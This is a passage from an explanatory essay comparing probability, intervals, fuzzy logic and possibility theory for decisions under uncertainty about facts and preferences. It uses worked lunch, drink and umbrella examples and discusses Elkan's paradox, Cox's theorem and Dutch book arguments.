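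value = h × (highest utility) + (1 − h) × (lowest utility),

where h runs from 0 for a complete pessimist to 1 for a complete optimist. They show that a rule which gives each interval a value inside it must have this form if its advice is not to depend on the choice of zero and unit. For a fuzzy number, they average the result over all levels.

Duck's lower ends average 3.5 and its upper ends 6.5, so even a complete optimist values it below ham. The figures for cheese are 6.4 and 7.6, so the man should buy cheese if h is above 0.5 and ham if it is below. Aliev and colleagues argue that h should be 0.5. They consider two tickets on an event about which nobody knows anything, one that wins if the event happens and one that wins if it doesn't. Each ticket is worth h. Tossing a coin to choose between them gives an even chance of winning whether or not the event happens, so h must be 0.5. Cheese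 and ham then tie, as they did when the man averaged over the two workmates' opinions.

Aliev and colleagues also find that the value of a gamble under this rule can depend on how much someone knows about its structure. Suppose a prize is worth between 0 and 10 and the chance of winning it is between 0 and 1. With h at 0.5, someone who applies the rule to each range separately values the gamble at 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. Someone who knows only that the result is worth between 0 and 10 values it at 5, twice as much.

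Engineers often use a different method, the centroid, which averages the possible actions, weighting each by its degree. Kreinovich warns that this can go badly wrong. If a car can swerve left or right around an obstacle and both are equally reasonable, the average sends it straight into the obstacle. The host makes the same mistake when she serves two spoons to a guest who takes either none or four. Kreinovich proposes considering only actions whose degree is above some threshold.

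### Possibility and necessity

Possibility theory uses membership degrees to represent incomplete knowledge. After hearing "about half", the man treats μ(w1) as the degree to which w1 could still be his colleague's weight. Dubois and Prade (2011), in *Possibility Theory and its Applications*, define two measures for any statement A:

Π(A) = the highest degree of any case in which A is true

N(A) = 1 − Π(not A).

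The possibility Π(A) measures how far A is compatible with what he knows, and the necessity N(A) measures how far his knowledge implies A.

Duck beats ham if w1 is above 0.7. Over that range, the degrees fall from 1/3 to 0, so the possibility that duck beats ham is 1/3, and the necessity that it doesn't is 2/3. He has to calculate this from the weight rather than the fuzzy utilities, because fuzzy numbers have the same dependency problem as intervals. For example, the possibility that duck beats fish is 4/9, but comparing their fuzzy utilities as if they could vary separately gives 0.76.

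Probability needs only one measure, because the probability of a statement determines the probability of its negation. *Possibilistic Logic over a Logic of Formal Inconsistency* (2026) calls this property self-duality, and possibility lacks it. If the man knew nothing about his colleague, "duck beats ham" and "duck doesn't beat ham" would both have a possibility of 1 and a necessity of 0. Possibility and necessity together therefore distinguish his ignorance from the even chances of a well-tested coin.

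Possibility measures also avoid the difficulty Destercke raised about the traveller to Brussels. When the analyst gives every weight on his list a possibility of 1, the possibility that the weight is above 0.55 is also 1, and it stays at 1 when he adds another weight to the list.

Dubois and Prade trace similar ideas to writers outside engineering. The economist G. L. S. Shackle measured how surprised someone would be if an event happened, and treated a set of events as no more surprising than its least surprising member. The philosopher L. J. Cohen held that guilt and innocence can't both be provable to some extent in court, and his degrees of provability behave like degrees of necessity. Zadeh's own example was how many eggs Hans can eat for breakfast, where the degree of possibility measures how easily he could eat them. Dubois and Prade distinguish this from plausibility. If everyone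 knows Hans is fasting, it is implausible that he will eat two eggs, even though he could easily do so.

### Possibility as an upper bound on probability

If the man rescales the triangle so that its area is 1, he can treat it as a probability density. The part above 0.7 then contains 1/18 of the area, so the probability that duck beats ham is about 0.06, far below the possibility of 1/3. The two differ because probability depends on the whole area above 0.7, while possibility depends only on the highest point there.

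Dubois and Prade connect the two by treating each level cut as a statement of confidence. The cut at level 1/3 runs from 0.3 to 0.7, and the man reads it as saying that w1 lies in that range with a probability of at least 2/3. At most 1/3 is left for weights outside the range, so the probability that duck beats ham can't exceed 1/3. Many distributions satisfy all such statements, one for each level:

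| Distribution of w1 | Probability that duck beats ham |
|---|---|
| Even from 0.2 to 0.5 | 0 |
| The triangle as a density | 0.06 |
| Even from 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.17 |
| Even from 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.33 |

The possibility of a statement is the highest probability that any of these distributions gives it, and the necessity is the lowest. This also means the degrees can be read as betting prices. The man would accept 34p for a ticket that pays £1 if duck beats ham, but he wouldn't pay anything to buy one.

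On this reading, a fuzzy number is a compact description of a set of probability distributions. Dubois and Prade admit that the set contains "arguably too many", but duck's average utility is between 3.5 and 6.5 under every one of them. Ham is therefore the better choice under all of them, so duck can be ruled out even though it might turn out to be her favourite.

Dubois and Prade mention that the degrees can also be read as a likelihood function. The degree for each weight is then proportional to the chance that the colleague would have said "about half" if that were her weight. A Bayesian who initially thought all weights equally likely would update on her remark to exactly the triangular density, which gives a probability of 0.06. The other reading of the same triangle allows any probability from 0 to 0.33.

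Possibility theory also has rules for choosing that use no averages. In the cautious version, which Dubois and Prade credit to Thomas Whalen, a poor result counts against an option only so far as it would be unsurprising. Put each utility on a scale from 0 to 1 by dividing it by 10. The score of a sandwich is then

the lowest value, over all weights, of max(1 − μ(w1), utility at w1).

Ham scores 0.7, cheese about 0.63 and duck about 0.38, so the man buys ham. But the rule compares surprise directly with utility, as if 0.63 of one were equal to 0.63 of the other. Dubois and Prade also say that such rules often fail to distinguish between options, and that the rules' axioms conflict with expected utility. They think the axioms are reasonable for one-off choices with only a few levels of value and big steps between them.

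### Where the numbers come from

All of these calculations depend on the triangle, and the man made up its corners. If he had put the right-hand corner at 0.9 instead of 0.8, the possibility that duck beats ham would have been 1/2.

Zadeh recalled in the *Mathware* interview that he met this objection early, when a linguist at one of his talks asked where the membership functions came from, since people mean different things by "tall". He answered that people are remarkably good at grading what they perceive. One can ask people to rate how tall someone of 5 feet 8, 5 feet 10 or 6 feet 5 is, on a scale from 0 to 10, and build a function from the replies. Zadeh also suggested letting people mark the scale with a blurred spot instead of a point.

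People can assign degrees, but not precisely. Kreinovich notes that an expert can say 7 or 8 out of 10 but can't tell 70 from 71 out of 100. Some researchers therefore use an interval of degrees, or assign a fuzzy degree to each possible degree. This leads to the same difficulty as putting probabilities on probability distributions.

In engineering the objection matters less, because designers can adjust a membership function until the lift runs smoothly or the rice comes out well. Forecasters are in a similar position. *Communicating Risk with Possibility, Not Probability* (2024) describes membership functions that people design with help from experts and past observations, such as one for how far a given depth of snow counts as "deep". An adviser could tune "about half" in the same way if many clients used the phrase and he found out what each of them wanted, but he can't do it from one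 phone call with one colleague. Zadeh had expected fuzzy sets to do best in fields such as law and the humanities, but he found that engineers accepted them much more readily.

### Deriving the degrees from decision theory

Lorkowski and Kreinovich, in *Likert-Type Fuzzy Uncertainty from a Traditional Decision Making Viewpoint*, try to justify the numbers using ordinary decision theory. A Likert-type scale is a row of ordered labels, such as 0 to 10, on which people mark how sure they are. Suppose someone picks the i-th of n labels, and we know only that higher labels mean greater certainty. Lorkowski and Kreinovich average over every way of giving the labels increasing probabilities, treating all of these ways as equally likely, and get i/(n + 1). A mark of 7 on a scale from 0 to 10 is the eighth of 11 labels, so it becomes 8/12, or 0.67, close to the 0.7 that fuzzy logic would use. But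 the derivation assumes that unknown cases are equally likely, the same assumption that gave the man two different "uniform" distributions over his colleague's weight.

They then ask why people put their marks where they do. A scale with few labels loses information, much as an air conditioner with settings at 65, 70, 75 and 80 degrees leaves someone who wants 72 slightly uncomfortable. A sensible rater would therefore make the steps between labels small where values are common or where mistakes are expensive. For a word such as "large", whose degree rises with x, Lorkowski and Kreinovich work out the best placement of the steps and let the number of labels grow without limit. The membership function is then

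μ(x) = [∫ (ρ(t)·c(t))^(1/3) dt, from the lowest value to x] ÷ [the same integral over the whole range].

Here ρ(t) is the probability density of the value t, and c(t) measures how fast the loss grows when someone acts on a value slightly different from t.

Suppose the man rates how far different flavour weights count as "large", and thinks all weights from 0 to 1 are equally likely. If mistakes are equally serious everywhere, the formula makes the degree equal to the weight, so 0.5 gets a degree of 0.5. If mistakes are eight times as serious above 0.5 as below it, the degree rises twice as fast in the upper half, because the cube root of 8 is 2, and 0.5 gets only 1/3. He would also give it 1/3 if mistakes were equally serious everywhere but he thought each weight above 0.5 was eight times as likely as each weight below it, so nobody could tell the reason from his ratings alone.

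Lorkowski and Kreinovich conclude that membership degrees contain information about both probability and utility. They think this explains why fuzzy methods often work better than methods that use probability alone. But expected utility also uses both, and keeps them separate. An adviser who treats a membership degree as a probability and multiplies it by a utility may count the same stakes twice. The adviser also needs to know whose stakes the degree reflects, since a mistake may have different consequences for the person giving the rating than for the client.

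The derivation describes an ideal rater. Lorkowski and Kreinovich don't claim that people do the calculation. They suggest that the formula could predict an expert's ratings from her utilities, but they report no test of it. Without such a test, the formula shows only that a rational person could produce ratings like these.

Kreinovich thinks results of this kind reconcile interval and fuzzy methods with probability, since he sees these methods as faster ways of solving some of the same problems. He argues that we can always find an expert's probability for an event by asking the expert to compare a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens with a lottery that pays $100 with a known chance. This works for "duck beats ham" if the colleague has a definite weight, because something then determines whether the ticket wins. In such cases fuzzy methods reduce to probability, but they are faster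 and offer a convenient way to record a vague remark.

The argument doesn't extend to every use of fuzzy sets. The host couldn't discover anything that would settle a ticket on "two spoons is sweet" or on whether the man prefers the letters to the piano. Lorkowski and Kreinovich's formula could explain how his sister came to write 0.7 for the letters over the piano, but it wouldn't show that 0.7 describes him better than 0.6.

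## The logic of the three methods and the arguments that only probability is consistent

Suppose the man fetching lunch also has to bring his colleague a hot drink. He gives a degree of 0.5 to both "she prefers tea to coffee" and "she prefers coffee to tea". The two statements can't both be true, so he might expect their conjunction to get a degree of 0, but some methods give it 0.5. Defenders of probability take such results as evidence that no other method is consistent.

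### "And", "or" and "not"

In fuzzy logic, the value of a compound statement depends only on the values of its parts. Cintula, Fermüller and Noguera, in *Fuzzy Logic*, treat this property, called truth-functionality, as part of the definition of the subject. Several rules have this property. The minimum rule gives "A and B" the lower of the two values and "A or B" the higher. For "A and B", the product rule multiplies the two values, while the Łukasiewicz rule adds them and subtracts 1, or gives 0 if the result is negative. All three rules give "not A" the value 1 minus the value of A.

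| Method | Prefers tea and prefers coffee | Prefers tea and prefers tea | Prefers tea or prefers coffee | Doesn't prefer tea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Minimum rule | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Product rule | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Łukasiewicz rule | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Possibility | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Set of utility functions | True under none | True under some | True under all | True under some |

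Suppose "she prefers tea" has a value of 0.5. The minimum rule then gives 0.5 to "she prefers tea and she does not prefer tea", which is impossible and should get 0. The Łukasiewicz rule correctly gives it 0, but also gives 0 to "she prefers tea and she prefers tea", which should get 0.5 because it only repeats the original statement. The product rule gets both wrong, giving each 0.25.

Probability gets both cases right because it isn't truth-functional. If two statements each have a probability of 0.5, the probability that both are true can be anything from 0, if they exclude each other, to 0.5, if they are the same statement. A truth-functional rule has to give the same answer in both cases because it uses only the two numbers, which don't change.

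### Why truth-functional degrees collapse

The same conflict arises at every value between 0 and 1. Suppose a system is truth-functional and keeps all the laws of classical logic, so that equivalent statements have equal values, contradictions have the value 0, and statements that are always true have the value 1. Suppose also that raising the value of one part of an "and" statement never lowers the value of the whole. Take any statement A, and let m be the lower of the values of A and not-A.

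1. Joining a statement to itself doesn't change its value, so "and" applied to m and m gives m.
2. Neither A nor not-A has a value below m, so "A and not-A" has a value of at least m.
3. "A and not-A" is a contradiction, so its value is 0. Therefore m is 0.
4. The negation of a contradiction is always true, so "not" turns 0 into 1. Whichever of A and not-A doesn't have the value 0 therefore has the value 1.

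Degrees between true and false are possible only if we give up either truth-functionality or some of the classical laws. Dubois and Prade (1994), in *Can We Enforce Full Compositionality in Uncertainty Calculi?*, argue that the choice depends on what the degrees measure. Degrees of truth for vague statements can be truth-functional, because vague statements needn't obey all the classical laws, but degrees of uncertainty about statements that are either true or false can't be.

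### Elkan's argument

The computer scientist Charles Elkan used a similar proof against fuzzy logic itself. Elkan (1994), in *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic*, which revised a conference paper from 1993, combined the minimum rule with the requirement that logically equivalent statements have equal values. He considered two classical ways of saying "if A, then B":

not (A and not B)

B or (not A and not B).

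Suppose a glass of iced tea is hot to degree 0 and sweet to degree 0.5. In fuzzy logic, "It isn't both hot and unsweet" has the value 1 − min(0, 0.5) = 1, while "It is sweet, or it is neither hot nor sweet" has the value max(0.5, min(1, 0.5)) = 0.5, although the two statements are equivalent in classical logic. Elkan proved that if such equivalent statements must always have the same value, then the values of any two statements are either equal or add up to 1. Since some statements have the value 1, every value must then be 0 or 1.

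The magazine printed replies alongside Elkan's article. Zadeh answered that Elkan had assumed the law of excluded middle, which says that "B or not B" is always true. The first formula is equivalent to "not A, or B" in fuzzy logic too, but deriving the second from it requires this law. For the iced tea, "sweet or not sweet" has a truth value of only 0.5. Dubois, Prade and Philippe Smets added that nobody in the field had seriously proposed keeping all the classical equivalences. George Klir and Bo Yuan pointed out that Elkan's proof used eight equivalences but his theorem stated only one, though that one is enough if it holds for every pair of statements.

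Elkan had anticipated part of Zadeh's answer. He showed that fuzzy values still collapse if they respect all the equivalences of intuitionistic logic, which accepts a statement only if there is a proof of it and also lacks the law of excluded middle. He accepted that they don't collapse if the system keeps only the equivalences its own rules produce, but he thought those allowed too little reasoning. Trillas and Alsina (2001) found in *Elkan's theoretical argument, reconsidered* that a fuzzy logic can even keep Elkan's law if it gives up De Morgan's laws, such as the one that turns "not both" into "not one or not the other".

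The replies to Elkan show that fuzzy logic does not collapse into two-valued logic. *Elkan's 'Paradox' and the Correctness of Fuzzy Logic* also rejects his argument, but adds that supporters of fuzzy logic still have to show that it describes vagueness or uncertainty correctly.

A simpler objection matters more to the man buying drinks. Christopher deSilva and Yianni Attikiouzel, also replying to Elkan, imagine that a plane has crashed and nobody knows whether a passenger, John Doe, survived. If "he is alive" has the value 0.5, the minimum rule gives 0.5 to "he is both dead and alive". Dubois, Prade and Smets answer that the rule is for partial truth, not ignorance. That defends fuzzy logic, but it also means the man shouldn't use the rule if his colleague has a definite preference that he doesn't know. The rule makes more sense if the two values describe how strongly each drink attracts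 her, since both can attract her at once.

Kreinovich argues that fuzzy logic does not have to calculate "and" from the parts alone. He treats the rule as an estimate for when nobody can ask the expert about every combination, since 30 basic statements have about a billion combinations. On this view, the man should use what he knows about tea and coffee, and apply the rule only where he knows nothing better. But then the right rule depends on the subject. Kreinovich reports that the designers of MYCIN, an early program for diagnosing blood diseases, thought their "and" rule described human reasoning in general, until they tried geophysics and needed a different one. Elkan also objects to fixed rules. If the evidence that a melon is red inside has strength 0.5, and the evidence that it is green outside has strength 0.8, the minimum rule gives 0.5 for its being a watermelon. But the two signs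 support each other, so the combined evidence should be stronger than 0.5.

### How possibility and sets keep the classical laws

In possibility theory, a statement is as possible as the most possible case in which it is true, and at least one case must have a possibility of 1. If "she prefers tea" and "she prefers coffee" each have a possibility of 0.5, the remaining case, in which she prefers neither, must have a possibility of 1. "She prefers tea and she prefers coffee" is true in no case, so its possibility is 0. "She prefers tea and she prefers tea" is true in the same cases as "she prefers tea", so its possibility is still 0.5. If the two preferences each had a probability of 0.5 instead, there would be no chance that she prefers neither.

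Probability, possibility and necessity are each partly truth-functional. Dubois, Prade and Smets explain that one can calculate the value of a "not" statement from the value of its part with probability, and the value of a compound statement from the values of its parts for "or" with possibility and for "and" with necessity. None of the three measures allows this for all the connectives. The abstract of *Possibility theory, probability theory and multiple-valued logics* describes mixing up the rules of possibility theory with those of fuzzy sets as a "pervasive confusion".

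A set of utility functions preserves classical logic because each statement is evaluated under every function in the set. Each function ranks tea above coffee, coffee above tea, or the two equally. No function ranks each drink above the other, so "she prefers tea and she prefers coffee" is false under all of them. If no function ranks the drinks equally, "she prefers tea or she prefers coffee" is true under all of them, even when neither half is true under all of them.

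This result is right if she has a definite preference that the man doesn't know, but it seems to claim too much if she has no settled preference. In that case, he can count only the preferences that all the functions share, and by that standard she prefers neither drink.

### Cox's theorem

In 1946 the physicist R. T. Cox tried to derive the rules of probability from common sense about belief. As Halpern, in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, explains, Cox represented each belief by a single number and required that, for some functions S and F,

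Bel(not A) = S(Bel(A))

Bel(A and B) = F(Bel(B given A), Bel(A)).

Probability satisfies both, with S(x) = 1 − x and F(x, y) = x·y. It avoids the collapse because of the condition "given A". Given that the colleague prefers tea, the man's belief that she prefers coffee is 0 and his belief that she prefers tea is 1. His belief in "she prefers tea and she prefers coffee" is therefore 0 × 0.5 = 0, and his belief in "she prefers tea and she prefers tea" is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.

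Cox then noted that one can group three statements joined by "and" in two ways, and both have to give the same number. So

F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z).

If F is also smooth enough, this equation implies that F is multiplication, apart from a possible change of scale. A similar argument restricts S. Cox concluded that any system meeting his requirements is probability, possibly on a different scale. For example, someone who reports the square of every probability would report 0.25 for an even chance, but has the same beliefs as someone who reports 0.5.

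Halpern found a gap in this argument. Grouping the statements shows only that the equation holds for numbers that occur as beliefs, and a finite list of statements supplies finitely many of those. He constructed a finite example that satisfies the two requirements with smooth functions but can't be rescaled into probability. One repair is to assume that beliefs come arbitrarily close to every number between 0 and 1, for instance by adding statements about an endless series of coin tosses, but Halpern doesn't find this assumption natural. *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (2017) proves a similar theorem for finite subjects from different requirements, so the gap doesn't seem fatal.

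The assumption that each belief is a single number is harder to defend. It implies that any two beliefs can be compared in strength, which Halpern calls a strong assumption. Possibility theory uses two numbers, and a set of distributions gives a range, so both fail Cox's requirements. Van Horn (2003), in *Constructing a logic of plausible inference*, defends the assumption on practical grounds, arguing that a single number is the simplest choice and that theories with two numbers lack the simple rule of maximising expected utility. This is a reason to prefer probability, but it doesn't show that the alternatives are inconsistent.

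Cox's theorem also assumes classical logic. *The philosophical significance of Cox's theorem* concludes that because of its logical assumptions, the theorem doesn't show that probability is the only coherent way to represent uncertainty. Colyvan (2008), in *Is Probability the Only Coherent Approach to Uncertainty?*, gives reasons for rejecting the assumptions such an argument makes about the nature of uncertainty. Probability can still be used without classical logic. Weatherson, in *From Classical to Intuitionistic Probability*, defines a class of probability functions for any logic. With intuitionistic logic, "she prefers tea or she doesn't" can have a probability below 1.

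### De Finetti's bets

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti treated a person's degree of belief in a statement as the price at which they would buy or sell a bet on it. Suppose the man gives 0.6 to "she prefers tea to coffee" and 0.6 to its negation. He should then be willing to pay 60p for each of two tickets, one worth £1 if the statement is true and the other worth £1 if it is false. The two tickets cost £1.20 and exactly one of them wins, so he is certain to lose 20p. If his degrees were 0.4 and 0.4, a bookmaker could buy both tickets from him for 80p and collect £1.

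According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, prices that break the rules of probability always allow some set of bets that guarantees a loss. In 1955 Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse, that prices which obey the rules never allow this, given suitable limits on the bets. The minimum rule fails this test, because someone who used its values as prices would pay 50p for a ticket on "she prefers tea and she prefers coffee", which can't win.

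The Dutch book argument has two premises, set out in *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013). The first is that someone who believes a statement to degree p should pay p times the prize for a bet on it. The second is that they should pay the sum of the separate prices for a set of bets. Neither is obviously true. Against the second, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who has $4 and needs $2 for the bus. He might accept either of two $2 bets but not both, because he would risk having to walk home.

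The man could also refuse to bet, or meet a bookmaker who took the other side and gave him a guaranteed profit. For this reason, many defenders treat the bookmaker as an illustration. Frank Ramsey, who had the idea before de Finetti, wrote that someone who broke the rules would choose differently depending on how the options were presented. The man pays £1.20 for two tickets that he knows are together worth exactly £1. The encyclopedia concludes that, given idealised assumptions linking beliefs to the value of bets, the argument shows that such a person evaluates options badly.

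Some critics object that the arguments for probability are circular. Brian Hedden points out that valuing bets in the standard way already assumes that the degrees assigned to a statement and its negation add up to 1. *Not Bayes* similarly argues that the assumptions have the probability axioms built into them, and that attempts to remove the circularity have failed.

The argument also assumes that the man would buy and sell a ticket at the same price. If his set of probabilities that she prefers tea runs from 0.3 to 0.7, he can refuse to pay more than 30p for the ticket and refuse to sell it for less than 70p. If he prices every ticket by the lowest and highest probabilities in his set, no collection of trades can give him a certain loss, because each trade has an expected gain of zero or more under any single member of the set. He may still pass up a certain gain, as in Elga's example of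 bets on rain.

### Lindley's challenge

The British statistician Dennis Lindley went further in *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence* (1987), challenging supporters of other methods to find anything those methods could do that probability couldn't do better. He illustrated the challenge with examples that others had handled with fuzzy logic and belief functions. In *The philosophy of statistics* (2000), he still held that uncertainties can combine only by the rules of probability.

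Part of his case rests on scoring rules, which penalise a stated degree for its distance from 1 if the statement is true and from 0 if it is false. Suppose the penalty is the square of that distance. Stating 0.6 for both a statement and its negation gives a total penalty of 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52, whichever is true. Stating 0.5 for both gives 0.50, which is always lower. Giving 0.5 to "she prefers tea and she prefers coffee" always incurs a penalty of 0.25, because the statement cannot be true, while giving it 0 incurs none.

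Zadeh answers in *Is Probability Theory Sufficient for Dealing with Uncertainty in AI* that probability can't express enough, especially about vague events and vague probabilities. As a test of his own, he asked in his reply to Elkan how likely Z is to be large when X is medium, if Z is very likely to be large when X is small and not likely to be large when X is large. A statistician could answer by choosing exact meanings for "small", "medium" and "very likely". Lindley could then say that probability had solved the problem, but Zadeh could object that the statistician had replaced it with a different one. The scoring rules don't settle this dispute, because they apply only when a statement turns out to be true or false.

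### Do the arguments apply to preferences?

If the colleague definitely prefers one drink and the man doesn't know which, "she prefers tea to coffee" is either true or false. The arguments for probability are then as strong as they would be for a statement about the weather, and she could settle his bet by telling him the answer.

If the man can't ask his colleague which drink she prefers, he might infer it from what she picks at the counter, though she might take the tea only because the queue for coffee is long. Van Horn treats vague statements in a similar way. Because "Jim is tall" may be neither simply true nor simply false, Van Horn replaces it with "Mary said that Jim is tall" and uses that as evidence of whether Jim is over six feet. The man can likewise use "she chose tea" as evidence of what his colleague prefers. But Jim has a definite height, whereas the colleague may not have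 a settled preference.

In that case the prices depend on the terms of the bet. Suppose there is a 40% chance that she prefers tea, a 40% chance that she prefers coffee and a 20% chance that her attitudes don't settle it. If tickets pay nothing when the matter is unsettled, a £1 ticket on either drink is worth 40p. If the bookmaker refunds the price instead, each is worth 50p, because 0.4 × £1 + 0.2 × 50p = 50p. If her choice at the counter decides the bet, the price also depends on what she would pick when her attitudes don't settle the matter. The prices follow the rules of probability in all three cases.

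Cox's theorem is about the man's beliefs, so it doesn't restrict what she wants. He could meet all its requirements and still lack a utility for each drink in the case where she has no settled preference.

### The need to rank options

The strongest reply for probability doesn't depend on bets, because the man has to bring back something however he describes his uncertainty. Suppose whichever of tea and coffee she prefers is worth 10 to her and the other is worth 0, while cocoa is worth 6 either way. If he brings tea, he acts like someone who is at least 60% sure that she prefers it to coffee. If he brings cocoa, he acts like someone who puts the chance between 40% and 60%. Savage proved that anyone whose ranking of options satisfies certain postulates ranks them by expected utility, with a single probability distribution. If the man's choices will imply probabilities anyway, he might as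 well choose those probabilities deliberately.

But he can rank all his options without satisfying Savage's postulates. Chu and Halpern (2003), in *Great Expectations. Part I*, prove that any ranking maximises some generalised form of expected utility, and that each of Savage's postulates adds a constraint. One of their examples ranks options by the lower of their expected utilities under two probability distributions. If the man's two probabilities that she prefers tea are 0.3 and 0.7, tea and coffee each score 3 and cocoa scores 6. Tossing a coin between tea and coffee has an expected utility of 5 under both distributions, so it scores 5. He can rank every option this way, but no single probability produces the same ranking, because it would make the value of the toss halfway between the values of tea and coffee, and so not higher than both.

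A Bayesian can object that someone who prefers the coin toss to either drink will, once the coin lands, be carrying a drink he ranked below the toss. This is a serious objection to that person's rule, but it relies on the independence condition about mixing in a third option, and having to choose doesn't by itself commit him to that condition.

Even if he accepts all the postulates, his choices don't determine a unique probability for each hypothesis about her preferences. Doubling all her utilities under one hypothesis and halving its weight relative to the other leaves his ranking unchanged. The usual theory separates probability from utility by assuming that a prize has the same value in every state of the world. Here the hypotheses are about the value of the prizes, so he needs some other way to set the scale of her utilities under each hypothesis. And if she has no preference between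 tea and coffee, the weights are his policy for serving someone undecided, so another man could use different weights without being wrong about what she wants.

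## Uncertainty about the world and about preferences in one decision

Some theorists propose using probability for uncertainty about the world, and intervals or fuzzy sets for uncertainty about what people want. Bellman and Zadeh gave an early version of this proposal in *Decision-Making in a Fuzzy Environment* (1970). In the decisions they studied, the goals and constraints are fuzzy, such as keeping a cost from being "substantially higher" than a stated figure, but the system the decision-maker controls need not be. The proposal is reasonable only if preferences differ from things like the weather in a way that makes probability suitable for the weather but not for preferences.

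### One umbrella, two unknowns

A father is deciding whether to put an umbrella in his daughter's school bag. Carrying it costs her 1 unit of utility, and getting wet costs her x. If the probability of rain is p, packing the umbrella is better than leaving it out by

p·x − 1.

He trusts the forecast, which puts the chance of rain at 0.3, but he knows only that x is between 1 and 5. Packing is therefore better by between 0.3 × 1 − 1 = −0.7 and 0.3 × 5 − 1 = 0.5. Another father knows that x is 3 for his daughter, but he hasn't seen a forecast and will say only that p is between 0.1 and 0.5. His interval also runs from 0.1 × 3 − 1 = −0.7 to 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5.

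The other methods also give the same result for both fathers. If each spreads his probability evenly over his range, packing is worse by 0.1 on average, so neither packs the umbrella. Neither packs it under minimax regret either, because packing could be worse by as much as 0.7, and not packing by at most 0.5. Under maximin, both pack it. If each father uses a triangular fuzzy number that peaks in the middle of his range, the possibility that packing is better is 0.83 for both.

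Under the proposal, however, the first father keeps his interval and gets no answer, while the second averages and leaves the umbrella out. Their calculations are identical, so the reason for advising them differently must be something else.

### Where a difference could come from

One possible reason is that only the second father has a common unit. If the first thinks x is equally likely to be 1 or 5, his average depends on the scale, as it did with the sandwiches. Packing is better above a 1/3 chance of rain if the harm of carrying is fixed at 1, but only above a 3/5 chance if the harm of getting wet is fixed at 1. The second father can change units freely because the same scale applies whatever the chance of rain. This difference is real, but it doesn't favour intervals in general, since minimax regret requires a common unit too.

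Another is that evidence will settle whether it rains, but can't settle how much the daughter minds getting wet if her preference is indeterminate. The 2023 paper *Optimal Consumption–Investment Problems under Time-Varying Incomplete Preferences* makes a similar distinction for investors. It treats imprecise tastes as part of an investor's preferences, and argues that regret-based methods suit only preferences that look incomplete because the analyst lacks information. But evidence settles many questions about preferences too. The daughter, for example, can say at teatime whether she minded getting wet. And nobody observes the 0.3 in the forecast, only whether it rained.

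The source of the uncertainty also affects what help to offer. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) describe someone who can't choose between two insurance policies. She may not know how likely she is to fall ill, or she may not know how much risk she is willing to bear. Medical statistics would help with the first problem but not the second.

Asking about preferences can also change the answer, whereas asking about rain doesn't change the weather. Nielsen and Rigotti tested whether forcing people to choose makes their answers less consistent. In their experiments, more than 1,300 people compared gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble paid $2 if it was and $14 if it wasn't. People could say they didn't know which they preferred. To encourage honest answers, the experimenters used each person's answers to predict her choice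 in a question she never saw, and paid her according to the prediction. They left "don't know" answers out of the prediction.

In the main sample, 39% said at least once that they didn't know. Uncertainty about the world doesn't seem to have been the main cause. Among people who were sure of their probability for an event, 36% gave this answer, compared with 43% of those who were unsure. The share was also about the same when the experimenters stated the probability of the event. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that the main cause was imprecise tastes, in this case attitudes to risk.

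When the same people had to choose, they produced cycles far more often. About 95% reversed at least one preference they had stated when "don't know" was allowed. These reversals were most common on questions that other people had said they couldn't answer, which suggests that the reversals weren't just slips. But people said they didn't know in only about 3% of comparisons, so forcing a choice may do little harm when the gambles are this simple.

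Uncertainty about the world, like uncertainty about preferences, can leave people unable to choose. *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* describes experimental tasks designed to detect this effect, in which about half the subjects behaved as if they had several probabilities for an ambiguous event. An adviser who sees a client hesitate therefore can't assume that the client's tastes are the cause.

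The last possible reason is the availability of frequencies. This is a good reason to use probability, but some preferences have frequency data and some facts about the world don't. Forecasters can count how often it rains after a forecast of 30%, while nobody has comparable figures for what one person wants. But people do collect data on tastes. The program that advised pregnant women about tests took its probabilities from women who had faced the same decision. If a survey of similar children found that x was about 1 for 80% of them and about 5 for the rest, the first father could use an average of 1.8 and leave the umbrella out. He would have better grounds for his probabilities than someone estimating the chance that an untested drug works.

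### When choices don't separate belief from taste

An adviser can follow the proposal only if he knows which uncertainty is about the world and which is about preferences. He may not be able to tell if he learns about someone only from her choices. Suppose the father watches his daughter pack her own bag and considers two explanations for what she packs.

| | First account | Second account |
|---|---|---|
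| Her probability of rain | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Utility with umbrella, if it rains | −1 | −0.5 |
| Utility with umbrella, if it stays dry | −1 | −1.75 |
| Utility without umbrella, if it rains | −3 | −1.5 |
| Utility without umbrella, if it stays dry | 0 | 0 |
| Expected utility with umbrella | −1 | −1 |
| Expected utility without umbrella | −0.9 | −0.9 |

In the second account she thinks rain is twice as likely, but everything that happens in the rain matters half as much to her. The probability of dry weather falls from 0.7 to 0.4, so the utilities in dry weather have to rise by a factor of 0.7/0.4 = 1.75. In general, one can replace the probabilities P(s) of the states with any other positive probabilities Q(s), and the utilities u(s) with

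u(s) × P(s)/Q(s),

and every option keeps the same expected utility. No choice she makes between such options could show which account is right.

The usual assumption that a prize has the same value in every state would rule out the second account, in which carrying an umbrella is more annoying on a dry day, but that assumption can be false. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) describes a woman whose husband is paralysed and may recover within a year. Suppose she is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he doesn't recover. If money is worth the same to her either way, she must think his recovery is 90% likely. But she might value money more if he recovered and could enjoy it with her. If it would then be worth three times as much, her indifference implies a probability of only 75%.

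Leonard Savage, whose theory relies on the usual assumption, admitted in a letter to the economist Robert Aumann that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it". Suppose the husband enters a trial in which he has a 50% chance of receiving a new drug and otherwise gets a placebo. Tsakas proposes asking the wife to bet instead on which pill he took, conditional on whether he recovers. She cares whether he recovers but, given the outcome, not which pill he took, so these bets reveal her beliefs.

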